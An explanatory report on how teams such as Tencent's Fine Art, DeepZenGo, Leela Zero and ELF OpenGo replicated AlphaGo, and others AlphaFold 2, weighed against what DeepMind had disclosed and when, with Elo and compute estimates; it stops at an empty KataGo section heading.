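# How other teams replicated AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, and what had been disclosed to them

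## What DeepMind demonstrated and what it disclosed

AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 are AI systems from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In October 2015, AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional at the board game Go on a full-sized board without a handicap, and by 2017 its successors were beating the best players in the world. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In late 2020 it won the field's blind test by a margin few specialists had expected to see for years.

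Other teams came close to these results or matched them within months or a couple of years, without DeepMind's code. The main Go projects were Fine Art, from the Chinese company Tencent, the Japanese DeepZenGo, the volunteer project Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF OpenGo. The main protein project was RoseTTAFold, from the University of Washington. It may have helped these teams to know that success was possible. But DeepMind had also disclosed some of its methods, and it disclosed far more to the Go teams, who had detailed papers, than to the RoseTTAFold team, who had a 30-minute talk. Any estimate of how much it helped just to know that success was possible has to start from what was public and when.

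### Go and the Elo scale

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A computer could in principle play perfectly by examining every continuation, but there are far too many. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game for Go, against 35 and 80 for chess. Those figures imply roughly 10^360 possible move sequences in Go and a little over 10^123 in chess.

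Chess programs did not search every possible game. They looked some way ahead, stopped, and scored the position with a handwritten formula, for which counting the pieces is a decent start. Nobody had a formula like that for Go, where every stone is alike and the value of a group can depend on a fight at the other end of the board. The strongest Go programs before AlphaGo instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising move sequences and averages their estimated outcomes. They got the estimates by playing games out to the end with quick, crude moves, and they reached strong amateur level. AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks that propose likely good moves (a policy network) and estimate who is winning (a value network).

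Success in Go is easy to recognise, since somebody wins. How much stronger one player is than another is a question for the Elo scale, on which a difference in rating implies an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and the score is the share of games won. Equal ratings give a score of 50%. A program that scores 76% against another is about 200 points stronger. Silver and colleagues equate a lead of 230 points, which gives a score of 79%, with roughly one amateur rank on KGS, a popular Go server.

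DeepMind later rated four versions of AlphaGo in one tournament, at five seconds a move. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* gives ratings of 3,144 for the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui, 3,739 for the one that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol, 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. The rating formula predicts that AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master would give it a score of 87%. In a separate match between the two, with two hours on the clock, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games, close to the predicted score.

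An Elo rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of opponents that produced it, so 3,700 in DeepMind's tournament and 3,700 on a public server may not be the same strength. A clean sweep also has no finite Elo value, because an expected score of 100% requires an infinite rating difference. A 60–0 record therefore puts a lower bound on the difference in strength but no upper bound. These limits make it hard to compare a replication with the original, because DeepMind never released a copy of AlphaGo for other programs to play against.

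### Protein structure, CASP and GDT_TS

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred of them, that folds into a particular shape, and this shape strongly influences what the protein does in the cell. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment, for instance with X-ray crystallography, is slow and can fail. Predicting the shape from the sequence is hard partly for the same reason that Go is hard, because the chain can bend at every link and no computer could try all the possible shapes. Training data is also harder to get than for Go, since a structure predictor has to learn mostly from structures already worked out in a laboratory, while a Go program can play itself to produce as many games as its owners can pay for.

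The best clue to a protein's structure comes from evolution. A multiple sequence alignment (MSA) lines up related protein sequences, position by position. If two positions tend to change together across the relatives, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. Before AlphaFold 2, most groups reduced the alignment to statistics on pairs of positions and trained a neural network to predict distances from them, according to the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi (2020) in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. Proteins with few known relatives provide little of this evidence, and alignments can also contain unrelated sequences.

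Researchers test their prediction methods through CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994 and draws more than 100 research groups. The organisers send out protein sequences, and the groups submit predicted structures before they or the organisers know the correct ones. CASP13 was in 2018 and CASP14 in 2020.

The usual score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and take one carbon atom from each amino acid. They count the percentage of these atoms that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), and average the four percentages:

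GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

A prediction with 60% of its atoms within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score about 84. As a rough guide, AlQuraishi says that random predictions score around 20, that about 50 means the gross shape is right, and that about 70 means the shape is accurate. Above 90, the small details are right as well, including the side chains that stick out from the main chain. GDT_TS does not measure side chains directly, but they tend to be right when the rest is. AlQuraishi considers scores above 95 to be within experimental accuracy.

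AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 was 92.4. It gave the best prediction for 88 of the 97 targets, and only five of its structures scored below 70. This surprised AlQuraishi, who builds structure prediction systems himself. After CASP13, he had published a forecast that the median would be between 70 and 90 in about four years. He did not expect scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s, though he admits that he never wrote that part down. When he first heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, he guessed a median of around 80.

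The evidence of surprise is weaker for Go. Silver and colleagues write that experts had thought a win over a professional "at least a decade away", citing three works. One is a magazine article from 2014. The other two date from 2000 and 2002, before Monte Carlo tree search was used in Go and more than a decade before AlphaGo's win. AlphaGo may well have surprised most of the field, but these references are weak evidence that it did.

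### Demonstrations, disclosure and replication

A *demonstration* is a public showing that a system can do something, such as by winning a match or passing a blind test. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in private on 5–9 October 2015, but DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016, so for every other team the demonstration dates from January 2016.

The *demonstration effect* is the change in what other teams attempt and achieve that comes from knowing that a result is possible, apart from any knowledge of how to reach it. AlQuraishi explains well why there might be such an effect. In an engineering problem, he argues, competent people know what a solution requires, and the open question is whether they have the resources. In a scientific problem, nobody knows how to reach a solution, and finding one might take a year or a century. Protein structure prediction was a scientific problem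 until AlphaFold 2, but "now we do know, that a solution is possible". He now regarded the remaining problems, such as predicting how several proteins fit together, as engineering.

His case also shows how hard the effect is to isolate, because he learned that the problem was solvable and heard DeepMind's talk about the solution at about the same time. He writes that before CASP14 he might have said such accuracy was out of reach without physics-based simulation. A score of 92.4 alone could not have corrected that belief, because DeepMind might have been running enormous simulations. He also had to hear that DeepMind was not running them, which is information about the method.

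This report distinguishes four *levels of disclosure*. With a *result*, outsiders learn that a system works and how well. With an *outline*, they learn the main ideas. A *method* is a paper detailed enough for a capable team to reimplement the system. *Artefacts* are the code, the data and the trained weights (the numbers that a neural network has learned). The level depends on what people learn and has little to do with the format. According to AlQuraishi, DeepMind's two talks on the first AlphaFold at CASP13 had enough detail for many groups to reproduce the results right away, but he found the AlphaFold 2 talk at CASP14 "almost entirely devoid of detail".

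In this report, *replication* means building a system that reaches a similar result without the original code or weights. This is looser than the usual scientific sense of repeating the same experiment, because the new system need not copy the original design.

### What was public, and when

| Date | What DeepMind showed or released | Level of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 27–28 January 2016 | AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui, together with the first AlphaGo paper | Method |
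| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol | Result (a stronger version than the one in the paper) |
| 29 December 2016 – 4 January 2017 | AlphaGo Master's 60–0 run in online games | Result |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo Master's 3–0 win over Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player | Result |
| 18 October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero paper | Method |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero preprint, which extends the approach to chess and shogi | Method |
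| December 2018 | Full AlphaZero paper in *Science* | Method |
| 30 November 2020 and the days after | AlphaFold 2's result at CASP14 and the talk about it | Outline |
| 15 July 2021 | AlphaFold 2 paper and code | Method and artefacts |

Go programmers got the first AlphaGo result and its method on the same day. Aja Huang, one of the paper's two lead authors, announced the news on their mailing list in a message that included the score against Fan Hui, the paper and the game records. One reply, signed Hideki, picked out the "interesting idea to train the value network". The paper described the number of layers in the networks, the 30 million positions from KGS on which DeepMind had trained them, the update rules, the search formula, and the hardware, including the 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips of the version that beat Fan Hui.

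With AlphaFold 2, by contrast, the result came out first, on 30 November 2020, and DeepMind published the method seven and a half months later. In between, outsiders had an outline of the method from DeepMind's talk. They knew, for instance, that the network worked on the alignment itself rather than on a statistical summary of it.

DeepMind published Go results and methods together in January 2016 and again in October 2017, when it reported AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the Lee Sedol version. The versions in between played in public long before DeepMind described them. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues call both the Lee Sedol version and AlphaGo Master "previously unpublished". DeepMind described the Lee Sedol version 19 months after it played, though its changes from the January 2016 version were fairly modest: larger networks, longer training, and a value network that learned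 from games played by the whole program instead of the policy network alone.

AlphaGo Master is the more interesting case. It had made its run through accounts named Magister and Master, in what Morris (2017), in *Google's AlphaGo AI Runs the Table on Asia's Go Champs*, calls unofficial games, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, posted about it on 4 January 2017. Only in October did Go programmers learn that it already used the network design, learning algorithm and search of AlphaGo Zero, with some human data and handcrafted features on top. For nine and a half months they had known that a program could beat top professionals sixty times in a row, while the only AlphaGo method in print belonged to a program some 1,700 Elo points weaker. This is about as close to a bare demonstration as the Go episode gets. It is still not very bare, since they had a working recipe to improve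 on. (The protein groups had an older recipe too, from the first AlphaFold, but AlphaFold 2 replaced much of that design.)

The AlphaGo Zero paper supplied the missing information. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), linked to the paper and the game records but not to any code. The two AlphaZero sources are mostly about games other than Go. In *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, a post on a Go players' forum, Uberdude (2018) noted that peer review had taken about a year from the preprint and that the final paper seemed to focus on chess and shogi.

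DeepMind never released the code or weights of its Go programs, so every Go replication had to start from the papers. The closest it came was a teaching tool, released in December 2017, that gave AlphaGo Master's estimated chances of winning in about 6,000 openings. With AlphaFold 2, anyone could read and run DeepMind's own code from 15 July 2021. Before then, other teams had seven and a half months in which to try to rebuild the system from the outline.

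## From the AlphaGo paper to Fine Art and DeepZenGo

The AlphaGo paper of January 2016 gave other Go teams far more detail than protein groups later got from a talk on AlphaFold 2. It even included the constants in the search formula.

### How the January 2016 AlphaGo worked

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks in sequence, using each one to train the next. Silver and colleagues started with 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, all by players ranked 6 dan or higher. (Amateur Go ranks count down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan.) They trained a 13-layer network on these positions to give a higher probability to the move the human had played. After about three weeks on 50 graphics chips, this policy network picked the human's move in 57% of positions it had not seen. The best published figure from any other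 group was 44.4%.

A network that imitates humans will also imitate their mistakes, so DeepMind next made a copy and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After one day and 1.28 million games, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, even though it did no search and drew each move from the probabilities it had computed.

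The value network was harder to train. DeepMind first trained it on the human games, but successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the self-play network generate 30 million games and took only one position from each. With this data the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. Training took another week on 50 chips, not counting the time needed to play the games.

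During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. The search runs many simulations, and each one walks down the tree of possible continuations from the current position. At every step it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations through that move, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the policy network gives one move 40% and another 10%. At first the bonus u is four times as large for the 40% move. After seven tries, that move's bonus is an eighth of what it would be if the move were untried, so the 10% move, if still untried, now has the larger bonus. The search therefore concentrates on moves that look good without ignoring the rest forever.

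When a simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, v. A much cruder policy, which needs 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds, also plays the game out to the end, with result z. The program averages them:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

DeepMind set λ to 0.5, so the two counted equally. The search adds V to the running average of each move that led to the position. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

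Silver and colleagues also measured how much each part contributed. On a single machine, the full program was rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 when it evaluated positions with playouts alone, and to 2,177 with the value network alone. The policy network mattered more, since removing it from the playouts-only version lowered the rating by another 959 points. The search worked better with the human-trained policy network than with the stronger self-play one. Silver and colleagues guess that this is because humans consider a wider range of promising moves. DeepMind therefore used the self-play network only to produce training games for the value network.

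### What DeepMind kept back

The paper also lists the 48 planes of input data and the learning rates, and the human games came from Go servers that other teams could use too. A competent team could therefore rebuild AlphaGo. DeepMind withheld the code, the weights and its later improvements, which were large. According to DeepMind's later ratings, the version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 was about 600 Elo points stronger than the one in the paper.

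Rémi Coulom, who wrote the rival program Crazy Stone, noticed that the paper also left out methods that had failed. According to pookpooi, in *Deep Zen Go*, a 2016 thread on a Go players' forum, Coulom put the cost of AlphaGo's hardware at a million dollars and thought that, with the failed methods included, the whole project might have cost far more. Teams copying AlphaGo could avoid much of that extra expense because the paper told them which methods worked. It did describe one failure, a value network that memorised its training games, which could easily have set another team back several weeks.

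DeepMind did disclose a few facts about later versions of AlphaGo. American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI* (2016) describes a talk that Aja Huang gave in July 2016. He showed a chart on which AlphaGo improved by one rank a month, and said it might now be able to give a professional a two-stone handicap, though nobody had tested this. In September, DeepMind published commentaries on the Lee Sedol games and on three games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Other programmers could learn from these disclosures how strong AlphaGo had become, but not how DeepMind had improved it.

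### Fine Art

Liu Yongsheng, who led Tencent's Fine Art team, described how the project began to the AI news site Synced in March 2017. On 28 January 2016, the day the AlphaGo paper appeared in *Nature*, Tencent vice-president Yao Xing messaged him to ask whether he was confident about building a Go AI. If not, Yao wrote, they could start with chess. Liu had no clear idea of how Go programs worked, so he asked for time and read up on them over the Chinese New Year holiday. When Yao asked again on 17 February, Liu still wanted to do more research, but he promised a demo within a month. It was ready on 4 March and played at about 5 kyu, which is intermediate amateur level.

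Yao sent his message five days before the first game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. The date strongly suggests that DeepMind's work prompted it. If so, he was responding to the Fan Hui result or the paper, but they came out together, so we cannot tell from the dates which mattered more. His mention of chess suggests that even then he was not sure Go was within Tencent's reach. Tencent made the project official only at the end of March, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee, and Quartz dates the start of development to that month. The Lee Sedol match may therefore have helped turn one engineer's demo into a funded project, though Liu does not say so.

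The program passed amateur 6 dan by the end of June. In August, Tencent entered it under a pseudonym on Fox Go, the company's own Go server, and on 23 August it beat a professional for the first time. That was just under seven months after Yao's message. DeepMind had started work on AlphaGo in 2014, with two people, and first beat a professional in October 2015, so Tencent covered roughly the same ground in about half the time or less. (The comparison is generous to Tencent, which is counting a game on a server, while DeepMind won a formal match.)

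Fine Art began to play under its own name on 1 November and beat Jiang Weijie, a world champion, the next day. On 19 November it played Ke Jie for the first time, winning one game and losing one. On 28 November it won five of six games against Park Junghwan, the top player in Korea. According to Liu, from 14 February 2017 it was winning about 90% of its games against national and world champions.

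This last improvement came six weeks after AlphaGo Master's 60–0 run. The run may have spurred Tencent on, but Fine Art had been getting stronger for almost a year, and six weeks is a short time to design and train something new.

In March 2017, Tencent entered Fine Art in the UEC Cup, an annual tournament for Go programs in Tokyo. Fine Art won all 11 of its games in a field of 30. AlphaGo did not compete because DeepMind had declined an invitation, according to Yu (2017).

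Thirteen people had built Fine Art, about half working on the algorithm and half on applying it, while the AlphaGo paper has 20 authors. Liu told Synced that the overall architecture "more or less follows" the paper's, with a policy network, a value network and a tree search, and training on human games and then on self-play. He said that his team had found new ways to generate better self-play data, which made the value network more accurate, and that Fine Art was much better than many other programs at capturing races, the fights in which two groups of stones each try to capture the other first. He also said that it used less hardware than DeepMind had reported for AlphaGo, and that the version for a single site was not much weaker than the one spread over many machines. The hardware claim is at least plausible, since AlphaGo's rating fell by only 250 Elo points when DeepMind ran it on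 one machine with eight graphics chips.

Liu gave no measurements for the other improvements and left the details to papers that Tencent planned to publish. One of these improvements resembles a change that DeepMind had made to its value network before the Lee Sedol match and had not yet published. Liu said too little to show that Tencent did the same thing. But anyone who read the first paper closely could see that the value network had learned from games played without search, and that it might learn more from stronger games.

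Tencent emphasized the help it got from professionals, including Luo Xihe, a 9-dan player it hired as a training partner. Once Fine Art could beat everyone on the team, the developers needed professionals to tell them how good it was and what it was doing wrong. The professionals did not supply rules for the program to follow. Tencent was well placed to find them because it ran one of China's largest Go servers.

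### DeepZenGo and the other programs

Tencent had no Go program when it started. In Japan, Yoji Ojima had been developing Zen for years and it was already among the best in the world. Hideki Kato had extended it to run on several machines at once. (He was the Hideki who had replied to Huang's announcement of AlphaGo.)

On 1 March 2016 the Japanese company Dwango launched DeepZenGo, a project to add deep learning to Zen. According to a translated summary of the press conference that pookpooi passed on, Ojima had approached Dwango because Zen was a personal project and he could not afford the servers or the work on deep learning. Dwango provided a specialist and hardware, and a team from the University of Tokyo and the developer of a leading shogi program also joined. The goal was to beat AlphaGo within six months to a year.

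The team supported this with a calculation. They thought AlphaGo was 500 Elo points stronger than Zen, and hoped to gain 400 points from better pattern recognition and 200 from other changes, which would have put them 100 points ahead. But in the tournament DeepMind reported in its paper, Zen was rated 1,888, about 1,000 points below AlphaGo on one machine and 1,250 below the version that beat Fan Hui. Zen's progress may explain part of the difference between the team's estimate and these results, as DeepMind had tested a commercial version on eight processors and Dwango was showing a newer one on 24. Even so, the team's estimate was optimistic, and it did not allow for improvements to AlphaGo. A much stronger version of AlphaGo began its match against Lee Sedol eight days after the press conference.

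DeepZenGo improved quickly. It reached 9 dan and first place on KGS in September 2016, as the American Go E-Journal reported. In November it lost a three-game match to Cho Chikun, a famous professional, winning only the second game. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who commented on the first game, thought that the program had played the opening and middle game at professional level and lost in the endgame.

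At the UEC Cup, DeepZenGo reached the final and lost to Fine Art, which had already beaten it in the earlier rounds. Liu described both games as close for the first hundred moves, but Kato, in comments relayed in the forum thread *Games from 10th UEC Cup*, said that Fine Art had "easily beaten" his program, which was running on a server with four graphics cards. A team that had started from nothing a year earlier had overtaken one with years of experience in computer Go. Tencent probably had more money to spend, and two games are a small sample, but the result suggests that once the AlphaGo paper was out, having an existing Go program was less of an advantage than one might have expected.

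Money seems to have been the main obstacle for the smaller teams. By March 2016, Coulom was buying graphics chips and adding deep learning to Crazy Stone, but he did not expect to catch up with AlphaGo because he could not afford the hardware. Other programs included CGI, developed by researchers in Taiwan, and Dolbaram, from South Korea. On 31 March 2016, Fortune carried a Reuters report that a team called China Computer Go would challenge AlphaGo by the end of the year. The report gave no details of the challenge, and no such match took place.

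### Did they reach AlphaGo's level?

None of these programs ever played AlphaGo, so the only way to compare them is through their results against human professionals. The Elo formula can turn a score into a rating difference. If a program wins a share p of its games, its lead over those opponents is

d = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

The sources disagree about Fine Art's overall record. Synced gives 406 wins and 128 losses up to 9 March 2017, while China Daily's *Chinese AI wins computer Go tournament* (2017) gives 388 wins in 509 games (so 121 losses) up to the same date. The forum thread also gives 388 wins and 121 losses, but up to 18 March. The difference doesn't matter here because both records come to a 76% win rate, or a lead of about 200 points. That figure understates how good Fine Art was by March, because it includes months of games by weaker versions. The 90% win rate that Liu reported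 from mid-February is a better guide, and it implies a lead of about 380 points.

AlphaGo Master's 60–0 record can only give a minimum for its rating lead over its opponents. A program that wins each game with 95.1% probability has about a 5% chance of winning all 60, since 0.951 to the power of 60 is about 0.05. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 515 Elo points, so with 95% confidence Master was at least that far ahead.

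| Program | Opponents | Result | Implied lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | About 240, but anything from −160 to +920 fits |
| Fine Art, all games to March 2017 | Over 100 well-known players, online | 76% | About 200 |
| Fine Art, from mid-February 2017 | National and world champions, online | About 90% | About 380 |
| AlphaGo Master, around New Year 2017 | Top professionals, online | 60–0 | At least 515 |

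On these numbers, Fine Art in the spring of 2017 was plausibly about as strong as AlphaGo Lee, roughly a year after the Lee Sedol match. It was probably weaker than AlphaGo Master. A program that wins 90% of its games would win 60 in a row only about once in 550 attempts. DeepMind's tournament also supports this, since it rated Master more than 1,100 points above AlphaGo Lee.

Of these two comparisons, the one with AlphaGo Lee is much looser. Five games are far too few to estimate a rating precisely, as the range in the table shows, and Lee Sedol played them slowly in front of the world's press, while Fine Art's opponents were playing online. Fan Hui did better against AlphaGo in fast games, losing all five of the slower, formal games but winning two of the five faster, informal ones, although people usually assume that fast games favour the computer. It is therefore hard to say whether Fine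 Art's score should be corrected, or in which direction.

Fine Art and Master make a fairer comparison, because both played online against strong professionals. But they played different sets of opponents, and the 90% is a rounded figure from Fine Art's own developers, who didn't give the number of games. Ke Jie played both programs, but his results don't show which was stronger. He lost all six of his games against Master, three online around New Year 2017 and three in their match in May 2017. Against Fine Art he lost 16 of 21, according to China Daily, including ten in a row after an update in February, according to Quartz. If those ten are among the 21, he had won five of the eleven games before the update and none of the ten after it. A player in his position would have had trouble telling a program 380 points stronger from one 800 points stronger.

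DeepZenGo was probably somewhat weaker than Fine Art. In November 2016, it won a game against Cho Chikun but lost the match, which is about what one might expect from the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Liu said it had a very good record against professionals by March 2017, but it had just lost twice to Fine Art.

When DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in May 2017, Demis Hassabis said that Fine Art and DeepZenGo had used similar techniques to reach around 9 dan, the American Go E-Journal reported. Nine dan is the highest professional rank, so he was ranking them with top human players rather than clearly above them. This seems a little low for Fine Art, given its results against champions since February. Hassabis had some reason to rate his own program above its rivals, but he also knew how strong Master was, and he was happy for other companies to use the research. He expected them to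 learn from DeepMind's next paper as well.

On 17 January 2018, Tencent's Fine Art gave Ke Jie a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before it made its first move, and beat him in 77 moves. According to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*, it had won 30 of its 34 two-stone games against professionals since an upgrade on 10 January. Huang had suggested in July 2016 that AlphaGo might be able to give a professional the same handicap.

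Winning 30 games out of 34 implies a lead of roughly 350 Elo points even after the handicap. Under the usual rules, two stones are worth about one and a half free moves. If a free move is worth one amateur rank, or 230 points, the handicap adds about 350 more, for a total of about 700. This estimate is rough, because the conversion comes from amateur play and may not hold for professionals. Still, 700 is well above the minimum of 515 for AlphaGo Master, so this version of Fine Art may have been as strong as Master.

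But by then Tencent had more than the 2016 paper to work from. DeepMind had published the AlphaGo Zero method twelve weeks before the upgrade, and Master used most of that method. For the months when Master's record was public but its method was not, the best evidence of Fine Art's strength is its 90% win rate against champions and Hassabis's estimate of 9 dan, both of which fall short of Master's level.

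## Rebuilding AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in the open

Fine Art and DeepZenGo were proprietary, so outsiders know little about how their developers built them. They know much more about the programs that followed the AlphaGo Zero paper of 18 October 2017, because several teams published their code and trained networks and publicly debated what DeepMind had meant. Unlike the RoseTTAFold team, these teams had a detailed method to work from, but it had gaps, and the open projects documented some of the problems those gaps caused.

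### How AlphaGo Zero trains itself

The first AlphaGo learned from human games and used separate policy and value networks. AlphaGo Zero starts from the rules and random play, and uses one network for both jobs. Given a position, the network returns a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A Monte Carlo tree search then runs 1,600 simulations from that position. The search works much as it did in the first AlphaGo, except that v entirely replaces the crude playouts.

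The search spends most of its simulations on moves that turn out well. The share of simulations that each move received, π, is therefore a better guide to good play than p was. The program chooses its move from these shares, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each position in the game then becomes a training example, and DeepMind adjusts the network to reduce

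l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad predictions of the result. If v was 0.6 and the player went on to lose, the term is 2.56, against 0.16 for a win. The second term sums each move's share π times the logarithm of its probability p. With the minus sign, it is smallest when p equals π. The last term discourages extreme weights, where θ is the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant (0.0001).

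Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1 and the search then spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it. For that move π is 0.5, so training pushes p up from 0.1 towards 0.5. In similar positions, the next search will try the move sooner and have more simulations left for the positions that follow it. As the network gets better at predicting the search's results, it gives each new search a better starting point.

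In AlphaGo Zero, each new network played 400 games against the current one and replaced it in self-play only if it won at least 55%. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in a preprint in December 2017, dropped this test and always used the latest network for self-play. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero in two sizes. The smaller, with 20 blocks of layers, played 4.9 million games in three days and beat the version that had played Lee Sedol. The larger, with 40 blocks, played 29 million games in 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master.

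Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, argue that attempts to replicate the first AlphaGo "really went nowhere" because human games were hard to get, and that self-play removed this obstacle. Fine Art and DeepZenGo are counterexamples. Self-play did let anyone make their own training data, but they had to make a great deal of it.

### Leela Zero and the 1,700 years

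Two days after the paper came out, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had already written a Go program called Leela, posted a timing test to the Go programmers' mailing list. As Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, explained, he had rebuilt the full 40-block network from the paper and run it on a GTX 1080 Ti, one of the best consumer graphics cards of the time. It took 93 seconds to evaluate 2,000 batches of eight positions. One self-play move needs 1,600 evaluations, or 200 batches, so his card would take 9.3 seconds for a move that took DeepMind 0.4. He then multiplied:

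9.3 seconds × 200 moves × 29,000,000 games ≈ 54 billion seconds ≈ 1,700 years

The arithmetic is right, although the 200 moves per game were a guess. His first estimate was seven years, based on the 64 graphics chips mentioned in the paper (64 chips running for 40 days do as much work as one chip running for about seven years). He asked the list to tell him he had missed a factor of 100, but nobody could. Another member passed on a report that DeepMind had used thousands of TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. The 64 graphics chips had only trained the network. DeepMind had left out how many machines played the games, and playing them took by far the most computation.

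The 1,700-year estimate is also for the larger version of AlphaGo Zero. At Pascutto's speed, the three-day version would have taken about 145 years, since its network was half as deep and it played about a sixth as many games. On the mailing list, Álvaro Begué suggested using 20 blocks with half as many features in each layer, which would cut the computation by a factor of eight. Pascutto thought 400 simulations a move might be enough instead of 1,600, which would cut it by another factor of four. Together these changes would reduce 1,700 years to about 53, divided among the participants. Pascutto expected about ten people to join, or 80 with a lot of luck. He also pointed out that starting with a small network would waste nothing, because its games could later train a bigger one.

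On 25 October 2017, a week after the paper, he released the code as Leela Zero. The project describes it as a "fairly faithful reimplementation" of AlphaGo Zero but warns that the code comes without weights. To produce them, volunteers installed a program that played games in the background on their own graphics cards and uploaded the results to a central server. Leela Zero's developers also made one small correction to DeepMind's design, adding an input to the network because the original made the edge of the board slightly easier for the network to detect when it played Black than when it played White.

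The project began with small networks and moved to larger ones. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that bugs slowed the project's learning for the first 10–15% of the run. Even so, Facebook's team, looking for an opponent, found that its 15-block network was the strongest open-source Go program by 25 April 2018, six months after the release.

### ELF OpenGo

Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 graphics chips, without needing volunteers. It released the code and a trained network on 2 May 2018, six and a half months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. Tian's *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* gives the training time for the 20-block system as two weeks and sums up what DeepMind had given the field as "Impressive Results, No code, No model".

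Graphics chips run this kind of network more slowly than TPUs, but the gap narrows when they evaluate many positions at once. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) therefore had 32 self-play programs share each chip, which raised the chip's output to about one move a second. DeepMind had reported 2.5 moves a second for a network of the same size. The team began with AlphaGo Zero's procedure and then switched to AlphaZero's, in which machines do not have to wait for one another. The switch made self-play more than five times as fast on Facebook's hardware.

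In April 2018 a prototype won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, including Kim Ji-seok, ranked third, and Shin Jin-seo, ranked fifth. The program ran on a single graphics chip with 50 seconds a move, while the players could think for as long as they liked and were offered a substantial bonus for winning. Twenty straight wins imply a lead of at least about 315 Elo points, by the same calculation that gave AlphaGo Master a lead of at least 515 from 60 straight wins.

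The team had kept changing the code while the prototype was training and could not reproduce it afterwards. For the paper, they trained another network from scratch. Training took 16 days and about 20 million games, and they report that the network was superhuman after nine days. They base this on games against the prototype, since the new network did not play the professionals. The final version was about 150 points stronger than the prototype.

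Tian and colleagues call their network "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block networks, and they could hardly claim more without a copy of those networks. The 20-block version of AlphaGo Zero was also an easier target than the 40-block version. In a rating table that Pascutto cited, it reaches about 4,300, almost 900 points below the 40-block version.

Once the system worked, the team ran experiments that DeepMind had not published. They trained two small networks for 12 hours, the first by AlphaGo Zero's procedure and the second by AlphaZero's, and the second beat the first 100–0. Doubling the simulations per move added about 200 Elo points even to the finished program. The program never fully mastered ladders, long forced chases across the board that human beginners learn to read in their first weeks.

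The ELF prototype also beat Leela Zero's network of 25 April by 980 games to 18, a gap of about 700 Elo points. The prototype's 20–0 record against professionals sets only a minimum on its lead over them, so Leela Zero could have been stronger or weaker than the professionals at that date.

Better evidence comes from Minigo, another open project. Its developers describe it as an independent effort by Go enthusiasts, using computers lent by Google and with no connection to DeepMind. In *Results*, their log of training runs, they report that the best network from their July 2018 run beat every professional who tried it but could not beat Leela Zero. Leela Zero had therefore probably passed most professionals by about the summer of 2018. It is less certain that it had passed the very best, because the developers don't name the professionals who played. There is less doubt about Leela Zero's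 later networks, because Wu found that the last few he tested, up to number 225, were much stronger than even ELF's final version.

Leela Zero's later networks were not an independent replication. After Facebook released its ELF networks, which could run in Leela Zero's engine, the project mixed ELF's games into its own training data. Wu thinks this probably made Leela Zero learn faster than it would have unaided. The last network before the mixing was number 157, and the strength of those after it came partly from Facebook's 2,000 chips, as well as from DeepMind's papers and the volunteers' own machines.

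### KataGo and the price of the recipe

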